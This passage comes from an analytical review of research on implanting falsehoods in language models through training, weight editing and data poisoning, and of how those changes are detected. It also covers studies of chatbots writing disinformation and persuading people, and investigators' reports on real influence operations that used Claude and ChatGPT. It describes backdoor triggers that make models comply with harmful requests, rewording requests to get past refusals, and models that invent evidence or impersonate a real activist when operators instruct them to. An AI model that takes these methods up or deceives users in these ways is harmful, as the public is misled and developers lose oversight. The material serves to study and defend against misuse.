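Prompted and document-trained models differed when the researchers challenged them. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the falsehood, while document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes cited invented details to defend it. Models held flagrant falsehoods less firmly. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the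 errors in a text.

Having Qwen3-32B reason for longer about whether its knowledge was reliable didn't help much either, as it reversed its position partway through no more than about 10% of the time. Larger models held the false claims at least as firmly as smaller ones, across several model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Adding a notice to each training document that it was false weakened only the flagrantly false claims.

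This is the clearest case so far of a published method doing something that a typed instruction doesn't, although the prompted model did about as well in tasks that didn't challenge the falsehood. The method would matter most to someone running a deceptive chatbot whose users argue back. Its advantage is probably smaller in practice than in these tests, because few users would argue as persistently as a model instructed to, and users can't rewrite the standing instructions of somebody else's chatbot.

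Implanting a falsehood can make a model bring up the subject where it is irrelevant. One model taught a false account of how regulators approved Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. The researchers made such mentions rarer by changing the training, but did not eliminate them. Users may become suspicious of a chatbot that keeps mentioning one drug or one referendum.

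### Why safety researchers implant falsehoods

An AI system that recognises a safety test may behave well only during the test. If researchers could make it believe it was in ordinary use, they could see how it would behave outside a test. They also implant false beliefs to check whether auditors can find a hidden change in a model, and to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible errors.

Training a new model for every false belief is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model to accept any fact that appears in a marked part of its prompt. On simple questions about false facts it had not seen in training, the model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original Qwen3-8B. However, it abandoned the false facts under pressure more often than models trained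 on documents about a single fact.

The original model often accepted the false fact but almost always said where it came from, and the researchers counted such answers as failures, so the 9% doesn't mean that the model usually rejected the fact. They also counted mentions of the source in the model's reasoning, which a chatbot's users might never see. The new method brought no improvement when they tried it in safety audits, partly because small models often already acted as if they believed statements in an ordinary prompt. An attacker using a small model could likewise use an ordinary prompt instead.

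Implanted beliefs are also useful for testing lie detectors, which are meant to separate a model that lies from one that is honestly mistaken. These tests require knowing what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers can't assume a model believes a claim just because they trained it on documents that assert it. *Did you lie?* (2026) notes that the models used in earlier tests may not have held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For that paper, researchers evaluated detectors on models whose beliefs they had verified. They also rechecked an earlier detector that reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. After they corrected its calibration code, it caught 73.2%.

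### Planting falsehoods in training data

Editing and document training both require access to a finished model. Data poisoning requires only getting false text into someone else's training data, so an attacker could in principle use it against a model they have no access to.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular training dataset, by replacing 0.001% of its tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the poisoned data were more likely to make harmful medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. The researchers poisoned the dataset, although an article by NYU Langone, the hospital system where the work took place, says they injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2 themselves.

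The poisoning had a small effect. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper as reporting a 4.8% increase in harmful content after vaccine misinformation replaced one million of 100 billion tokens. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same level of poisoning, which presumably includes errors a clean model would also make. The errors also spread to medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted. Poisoning would be much harder for an attacker to control than an edit, because most answers stay correct and some of the new errors are unrelated to the chosen message.

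*Layer of Truth* (2025) describes a case with more control, in which researchers further trained existing models on text containing chosen false facts. One model that had answered "puck" began to answer "ball", both to a direct question and in a true-or-false format. Answers tended to stay stable for long stretches and then switch rapidly, and a higher proportion of false text produced more false answers. Roughly 25–35% of answers were ambiguous regardless of that proportion, so even heavy poisoning did not give full control over what the model said.

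In a better-known study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise all of them, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They did not test false facts, although the result is often taken to mean that a few hundred web pages can teach a model a lie. Their poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In further experiments, a trigger made models switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

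Implanting a false fact may well take more documents than implanting a response to an obscure trigger phrase. The rest of the training data contains nothing about how to respond to the phrase, but it may include thousands of pages about who won a particular election. The number could be lower for an obscure claim with few true statements to compete with, but we can't tell from this experiment. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the effects survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching effect slowly weakened.

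The same limit applies to work that builds on the figure. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training dataset. At that rate, getting 250 documents into a dataset would take about 190,000 attempts, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting. The estimate helps explain how text gets into training data, but a propagandist couldn't assume that 250 documents would implant a false fact.

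### Finding and removing an implanted falsehood

A ROME edit leaves a mark that researchers can look for. It adds a simple matrix *N* to the layer's original weights *W*, giving *W*′ = *W* + *N*. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple matrices in order of strength:

*W*′ = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *σ*₃*u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Here each *σ* is a strength, and each *u* and *v* is a list of numbers that sets a direction. An edit has to be strong to override what the model already knows, so it tends to show up in the first few terms. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed those terms and checked whether the model returned to its original answer. They also trained a tool to work out the implanted answer from the altered weights alone, without knowing what question the edit concerned. The table gives their results for ROME, in percent.

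| Model | Tool identified the implanted answer | Original answer restored | Implanted answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99 | 95 | 1 |
| GPT-J-6B | 98 | 80 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96 | 80 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 63 | 26 |

Removal worked worst on Qwen2.5, one of the two newer models, where the falsehood survived in about a quarter of cases. Sometimes removal eliminated the falsehood without restoring the original answer, which would still thwart an attacker.

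*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) is more pessimistic. Its detector found edits by ROME and a related method with high accuracy, but it had to be trained for each method and did not generalise well to unfamiliar ones. The paper also describes weight edits as hard to undo without the original model. Youssef and colleagues needed no original weights, but they worked mainly with single edits that leave this particular kind of mark, which probably explains part of the disagreement. *Position* (2025), a paper on the dangers of model editing, adds that some detectors need a list of facts that might have been changed, which someone who has just downloaded a model is unlikely to have.

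Falsehoods from invented documents are harder to find by looking inside the model. Slocum and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether it treats a statement as true. Standard probes usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. The researchers then trained stricter probes on Llama 3.1 8B to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

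Many disinformation campaigns are about recent events, so the claims that best escaped detection are also among the most useful to such campaigns. A false closing time for the Mill Street polling station would probably escape detection too, because little in the model's training data would contradict it.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief by checking whether words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in a model's activations as it answered. These words surfaced when the original model dealt with a false fact, but in a model trained on documents about that fact, they surfaced no more than they did for true facts. The study also found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real places and things from invented ones, even though their scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed. A test of that ability might therefore reveal tampering that ordinary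 benchmarks miss.

Questioning the model can also reveal an implanted claim. When Slocum and colleagues asked document-trained models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted claim. This resulted from a quirk of the training documents, so the same question might not work on other models.

Comparing the altered model with the original is more promising. Slocum and colleagues did this for a basic version of document training. They ran both models on ordinary web text unrelated to the false claim, and the differences in activations still revealed the claim's subject. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) develops another comparison method and tests it on cases that include a false claim that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban. These comparisons suit cases like PoisonGPT, where the genuine model is publicly available. They are less useful against poisoned training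 data, because the developer may never have had a clean model to compare.

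## Tests of unmodified models: writing falsehoods on request and persuading people

A propagandist who wants a false story about a referendum could implant it in a model, but could also just ask an ordinary model to write it. Asking an ordinary model is the baseline against which to compare most of the uses described so far. Researchers have tested how often unmodified models write falsehoods on request, and whether people believe those falsehoods.

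### Articles and posts on request

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023), in *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, asked ten models to write news articles supporting 20 false or misleading stories, taken mostly from fact-checkers. The stories included claims that Ukraine hosts secret American biological laboratories and that Nigerian voters could print their own voting cards. Each model wrote six articles per story, three from a headline alone and three from a headline and a short summary, for a total of 1,200. Team members read the 840 articles from seven of the models, and GPT-4 rated the rest.

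Of the seven models whose articles people checked, five never refused or added a disclaimer. Falcon, an open model, refused 35 of its 120 requests and attached a disclaimer to 11 other articles. ChatGPT refused three requests and attached 12 disclaimers. Llama-2, one of the models that only GPT-4 checked, apparently refused 42 requests, but GPT-4's counts were unreliable. For Falcon, GPT-4 counted 17 refusals and 52 disclaimers, while human readers counted 35 and 11.

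These models are long out of date, so the refusal rates are now mainly of historical interest, but two other observations are more relevant today. The models invented names, events and statistics to support the stories, so ordinary hallucination already helps a propagandist as long as the model follows the brief. Vykopal and colleagues had also tried models without instruction training, but found them too erratic to use. An induction method that made a model worse at following a brief would therefore make it less useful to a propagandist. The researchers did not measure how convincing the articles were, and they argued that publishing their results would help bad actors only marginally.

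A later test was closer to the Mill Street example. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, dating from 2019 to April 2024, on 2,200 requests for material that a British election disinformation operation might use, including news articles, fake profiles, posts and replies. Some requests were for false claims about members of Parliament, and others were for false information about when, where or how to vote in a particular area. Most of the models complied with plainly worded requests. The few that refused also refused harmless requests about elections.

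Williams and colleagues then tested whether the text could pass as human in experiments with 2,340 people. For most models released since 2022, readers failed to recognise the text as machine-written more than half the time. Text from two of the models passed as human more often than text written by people. This doesn't mean readers believed the claims, but unmodified models could already write the human-sounding posts that a consultant running forty fake neighbours would need.

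### Health chatbots with hidden instructions

A deceptive chatbot is a harder test because its answers reach users unedited. Modi, Menz and colleagues gave five models a standing instruction to answer health questions incorrectly and in an authoritative tone (*Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, 2025). Businesses normally use such instructions to adapt a model to their products, and users can't see them (Cyprus Mail, *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information*, 2025).

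The researchers left the models' weights unchanged and asked each model ten questions, twice each. According to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious, False Health Information*, these included whether sunscreen causes skin cancer, what spreads HIV, and whether garlic is better than antibiotics for an infection. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta gave false answers all 20 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so eight times, for a total of 88 false answers out of 100. The false answers were confident and used scientific jargon and fake references to seem plausible.

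The sample is small, and several questions were about popular myths, for which training data probably contains plenty of ready-made arguments. The figures also count only answers to single questions, so they don't measure whether the chatbots would have kept to the falsehood when a user argued back, the situation in which Slocum and colleagues found prompted models weakest.

In a follow-up, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots in late November 2025 through the interfaces the public uses. They made 90 requests for disinformation about six health myths. Thirty were direct and 60 were indirect, since rewording a request can sometimes get past a refusal. They counted an answer as disinformation only if it presented a false claim as fact, without a correction or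 disclaimer.

| Chatbot (model) | Disinformation from 30 direct requests | Disinformation from 60 indirect requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 46 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 52 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 35 |

ChatGPT and Google's chatbot produced disinformation in response to direct requests in a 2023 test but produced none in 2025. Microsoft's Copilot became less strict, refusing every direct request in 2023 but complying with almost half in 2025. Copilot and ChatGPT were running closely related OpenAI models, so the safeguards each company puts around the model probably explain much of the difference.

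The two studies' results, 20 false answers out of 20 for GPT-4o and none for ChatGPT, aren't directly comparable, because the researchers wrote the chatbot's standing instructions in the first study and typed requests into a finished product in the second. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison for newer models under standing instructions. The researchers instructed four models to argue for a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94% and Gemini 3 Pro in 88%. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21%, and usually argued against the theory instead.

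Claude had refused every health request on Anthropic's own site, but a newer Claude model nearly always complied when outsiders wrote its instructions. The requests also covered a different subject, so the change of access may not fully explain the difference. All four developers have since released newer models, so these rates may be out of date.

Open models matter more in the long run because developers can't recall weights that people have downloaded. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports that the open models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 produced nearly all the medical disinformation that researchers requested. GPT-4o, accessed through Copilot, complied with 35 of 50 requests and refused the rest.

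### What a modified model would add

When a written instruction is enough to make a model write falsehoods, a method that damages the model's knowledge adds little. Four of the five models in the first health study already gave false answers every time, so modifying them could not have raised that rate.

Damaged knowledge could even make a model worse at lying on instruction, because the model has to know the truth to avoid it. Suppose general induction has left a model with the false belief that garlic is better than antibiotics for an infection. If an operator tells this model to answer incorrectly, it may correctly reply that antibiotics are better.

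Costello and colleagues come closest to measuring marginal uplift directly, although they were studying something else. In their first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had fine-tuned to remove almost all refusals. In the second, 814 people talked with the standard GPT-4o under the same instructions. Both versions tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the modified model raised belief by 13.6 points and the standard one by 11.9:

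*marginal uplift = 13.6 − 11.9 = 1.7 points*

The 95% confidence interval is −0.4 to 3.9, so the true difference could be zero. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately. FAR.AI's fine-tuning removed refusals instead of implanting falsehoods, so the comparison doesn't test an induction method. But it shows that a modified model may add little when the ordinary one already does what the operator wants.

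However, ordinary models may stop complying. When GPT-5.2 was instructed to promote conspiracy theories, it lowered belief in them by 14.0 points. If it were the attacker's only alternative, the modified GPT-4o's advantage would seem to be 27.6 points instead of 1.7. Developers can clearly make refusals stricter, and if all of them did, modified models would become more useful to attackers, as would papers that explain how to modify them.

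But the baseline is the attacker's best alternative, so one capable model that complies is enough to keep marginal uplift low. Three of the four newer models in this study complied, and open models that comply today will remain available even if their successors are stricter. An attacker who keeps getting refusals also needs a more obedient model, and general induction doesn't provide one. A model that has become less accurate may still refuse to write about vaccines and autism.

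Targeted induction would gain more from stricter refusals. A model trained to treat a falsehood as true can state it without being told to lie, so it may not refuse. But anyone who can train a model could choose an open one that rarely refuses. Stricter refusals would therefore help targeted induction most if open models also became strict, or fell far behind closed ones in ability.

### Propaganda that people read

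For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 US adults in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. They took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with an article's main claim.

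| What respondents had read | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the main claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from better-written input | 46.4% |
| The best of three articles from better-written input | 52.7% |

The last figure overstates the model's persuasiveness, because the researchers chose the best article on each topic by how many respondents agreed after reading it. A propagandist would have to run a survey to do the same. By the other figures, an outdated model was already about as persuasive as professional propagandists once somebody had removed the articles that missed the point. General induction would probably produce more articles like the two that a human editor had to throw out.

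Respondents gave their opinions right after reading, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasted. Some of the six claims were false and others were debatable, so it also can't separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of argument.

### Persuasion in conversation

Models persuade people more in conversation than with a single message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. They measured persuasion as the difference in opinion between people who had such a conversation and a control group who did not. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. About 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

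The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. The most effective was presenting a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

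They also tested a way of modifying models that would suit a propagandist better than induction does. A second model predicted which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot used that one regardless of whether it was true. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about six points to about nine, matching or exceeding that of a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. This result suggests that someone willing to alter a small open model could gain more from published work on persuasion than from work on hallucination.

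Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before three elections and reported the results in *Nature* in 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and rely on facts, and the participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

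The effects in the United States were modest, and most of the shifts were too small to change how anyone planned to vote. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, writes that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* instead reports the larger shift among Harris voters, who moved almost four points, compared with about 2.3 for Trump voters. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the overall effect at two to three points, about a third of which remained a month later.

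In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opponents of a candidate by about ten points. They became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

Models have also become more persuasive relative to people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) compares AI with ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It reports that AI was more persuasive than the experts. An attacker using an unmodified model can therefore already produce persuasive text that compares well with the work of the best writers a campaign could hire.

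### Talking people into conspiracy theories

In the political experiments, chatbots mostly argued for positions on which reasonable people disagree. Costello and colleagues tested something closer to disinformation. Across their four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false.

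The standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against one, a difference that was not statistically significant. People also rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a theory. However, large changes in belief were more often towards the truth. With the version of GPT-4o that had its refusals removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory, while 7% moved that far towards one.

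Everyone whom a chatbot had misled then talked to a second chatbot, which corrected the false claims. With the standard GPT-4o, this lowered belief by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started. The correction came within minutes, and the second chatbot could read the whole earlier conversation. These were ideal conditions, which victims of a real campaign would rarely get. Because the researchers had to correct people immediately for ethical reasons, the experiment can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

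In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, that share rose by only about nine points, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from chance. People apparently became more inclined to believe the theory without becoming much more willing to repeat it, so an operation with that effect would have trouble moving up the Breakout Scale.

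### Does falsehood itself persuade?

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the most persuasive chatbots were also among the least accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also estimated what would happen if a chatbot combined all the most persuasive settings:

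| | Average chatbot in the study | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, everyone | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift in opinion, people who had disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

If false claims persuade people better than true ones, a method that made models less accurate could make them more persuasive. But a chatbot that makes 22 claims instead of six may be less accurate just because it runs out of true ones and starts inventing. David Rand, who worked on this study and the voter and conspiracy studies, favours that explanation, and told Science News that a chatbot looking for more and more facts will "eventually" run out of good ones.

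Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than the same model under the standard instruction to use information. Its estimated persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, which could easily be chance. Across all their conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims.

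The test with fabricated information was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. At the study's average of 5.6 claims per conversation, that is about one more inaccurate claim per seven conversations. Such a small increase could hardly have visibly changed opinions, even if falsehoods are very persuasive.

Costello and colleagues changed accuracy much more. In their third experiment, with 818 people, they told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its effect when it argued against a theory hardly changed. At first sight, falsehoods accounted for more than half of its persuasive effect when arguing for a theory.

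Part of the drop has another cause. In 14.8% of these conversations the chatbot did not try to promote the theory, and often ended up arguing against it, which lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. In the rest, it kept about 64% of its earlier effect, or roughly 7.6 points. Together these nearly account for the result:

(0.852 × 7.6) − (0.148 × 14.4) ≈ 4.3 points

The chatbot lost about seven points, about four from weaker arguments and three from conversations in which it did not follow its instructions. Even those four points may not be entirely due to the missing falsehoods, since a chatbot that has to be truthful may also argue more cautiously.

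The newer models in the fourth experiment provide another comparison:

| Model, when told to promote the theory | Share of claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2, which usually argued against it | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

Among the three models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims had the largest effect. This counts against the idea that more falsehoods mean more persuasion, but it doesn't prove that falsehoods are useless, because the models differ in many other ways. Accurate claims can also mislead if a chatbot chooses suggestive facts and leaves out the context that would explain them. In the most accurate quarter of the standard GPT-4o's conversations, belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points.

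The two studies' results probably differ because of what the chatbots were arguing for. On a contested question such as a tax or a housing policy, there are enough true facts to support either side, so permission to lie adds little. A false conspiracy theory has less real evidence in its favour, and a chatbot can make up for that by inventing some. The same is often true of disinformation, so false claims probably do contribute to its effect. In the podcast *The Persuasion Machine*, Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discuss the finding that claims need not be true to be effective.

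None of this makes general induction more useful, because the invented claims helped by supporting the theory under discussion, and an unmodified model produced them on request. GPT-4o made far fewer false claims when the researchers told it to be truthful, which suggests that it could often distinguish its true claims from its false ones, an ability that general induction would weaken.

The experiments are less informative about falsehoods that need no argument. A voter who reads a false post saying that the Mill Street polling station closes at six has no earlier opinion about the closing time and may believe it. The post's effect depends on whether it looks genuine and reaches the voter in time.

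### People who can scroll past

Participants in these studies had agreed to take a survey, usually for money. Goldstein and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes, so their results describe people who were paying attention. Participants didn't have to notice the message among hundreds of others, and no opposing campaign competed for their attention. On a real social media feed, most people would never start the conversation.

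Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could stop after two turns without losing pay, but they continued for seven turns and nine minutes on average. This suggests that people can find a political argument with a chatbot engaging once it has begun, and that an operator's main difficulty is getting them to start.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, treat persuasion as two steps, in which a person first has to receive a message and then has to accept it:

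*share of the audience persuaded = share who take part × share of those who are persuaded*

In a survey, the first number is close to one. In experiments with about 10,400 people, chatbots were roughly as persuasive as videos and campaign advertisements. One conversation raised support for giving illegal immigrants the lower in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about five of those points remained a month later.

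They then tried to recruit people through advertisements on Meta's platforms, with an offer of $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 went on to write at least two messages to the chatbot, which is 0.9%. If the lasting effect on those people were five percentage points, as in the survey, the effect on the whole audience would be

0.009 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0004

or about four people in 10,000. The true figure could well be lower, because the transcripts suggested that survey participants were easier to engage or persuade than people who came through the advertisements. The researchers also asked 12 experts how well survey results for video advertisements carry over to real campaigns. The median guess was that the real effect is 14% of the one in the survey, but the guesses ranged from 1% to 60%.

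A propagandist could probably reach people better through a chatbot they already use for other things than through an advertisement inviting strangers to discuss immigration. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, gave Science News the example of a chatbot that tells someone asking about dinner that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. A propagandist who controlled a popular chatbot could avoid much of the difficulty of recruiting people, but would first need to make a chatbot popular or corrupt one that already was.

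Fake accounts can also join arguments that people are already having. Posing as human may not make them more persuasive, since Chen, Kalla and colleagues found no difference between a chatbot that claimed to be human and one that said it was an AI. Posing as human could still help them get a reply, although real operations have often struggled to find any audience.

Low participation reduces the effect of ordinary and modified models alike, so it also reduces the difference between them:

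*uplift across the audience = share who take part × (effect of the modified model − effect of the ordinary model)*

If 1% of the audience took part, the 1.7-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o would amount to an average gain of 0.017 points on a 100-point scale across the whole audience.

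## What investigators found in real influence operations

People who run influence operations rarely publish their methods, but many use commercial chatbots, and the companies that provide the chatbots can see what these people ask for. Anthropic and OpenAI ban such users and publish reports on some of them. These reports help show whether each operator needed a model that gave wrong answers or one that followed instructions.

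How an operator works should show whether they need a model that gets things wrong or one that follows instructions. The first kind of operator would accept whatever falsehoods the model produced, while the second would choose the message and correct or discard drafts that strayed from it.

### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic describes nine influence operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It presents them as notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

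| Who ran it | Some of what they used Claude for | Breakout Scale category |
|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Writing articles and rewriting real ones with a political slant | Two |
| Turkish company selling an election platform aimed at Malaysia | Software for targeting voters and running about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Russian-speaking operator at a radio station in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, briefings and staff contracts | Four |
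| People working for Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | None given |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals and content in six languages | Three |
| Lone operator in Bangladesh | Invented news stories and headlines | Three |
| Iranian opposition movement in exile | Impersonating a real activist and profiling people inside Iran | Two |
| Political marketer in Kenya | Tweets in batches of 50 | One |
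| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Testimony for a UN body, files on critics, and about 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |

The French agency, LKM Company, was behind the network of at least 8,913 articles mentioned earlier. The articles appeared in about 20 languages, averaging roughly 127 per site. Claude wrote some from scratch and based others on the work of real journalists, always in a fixed format with exact length limits. Sometimes the agency had one story rewritten with opposite political slants for different audiences. It appears to have taken whichever side its clients paid for, so it needed precise control over the slant.

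The Bangladeshi operation comes closest to mass-producing falsehoods. Its operator wrote a program that asked Claude for batches, each containing 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which implies about 100 batches. The operator intended the stories for livestreams to rural viewers with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

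This operator left much of the invention to the model, but every story had to favour the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024, and attack its opponents. A false story that flattered a rival would have been useless. An unmodified model invented the stories on request. The hard part seems to have been keeping access to the model, since the operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. Anthropic found matching videos on several platforms but no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

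The Central African operation spread furthest of those that Anthropic rated. Its operator worked in Bangui, the capital, and used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into daily material for Radio Lengo Songo. Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried the material. According to an investigation that Anthropic cites, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. The operation could therefore reach listeners years before it had a capable language model.

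The same operator had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also scored staff articles against political criteria and recommended which staff to keep and which to dismiss. A model has to read carefully and apply rules correctly to do this work, so a less accurate model would have been less useful to the operator.

In the Russian state-media case, four people used Claude as a sub-editor for outlets such as Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. One was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who also amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. As noted earlier, an operator in this case told Claude to drop its caveats about unverified claims.

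That instruction produced confident wording without any change to the model's weights. A confidently wrong model would have left out the warnings without being told to, but this would have saved the operator only a sentence of typing. The operator would also have lost some information, because Claude's warnings showed which claims were weakest and most likely to cause trouble if somebody checked them. Anthropic matched some of Claude's output to published material, from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast.

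The Iranian opposition group ran something close to a deceptive chatbot. It had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators kept their instructions in files the model read in every session, so standing instructions were apparently enough here too. They also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts, but the impersonation itself depended on accuracy, because errors about the activist's opinions might have exposed it.

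### Accurate text under false names

In several operations, the main deception was about who was speaking. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. Its operators drew on reporting from a real regional newspaper, and the X accounts that posted the comments linked to genuine news stories.

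The other group produced comments and cartoons against American tariffs. Accounts connected to it also falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. This was the most plainly false claim in the case, but none of those accounts appears to have posted text from OpenAI's models. The operators may have used another model or written the posts themselves.

A Russian operation went much further in borrowing true material. It used the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an expert community in Israel and had a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles investigators checked on the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere. One paper on migration appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. The operators used ChatGPT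 mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, in English that hid their Russian origins.

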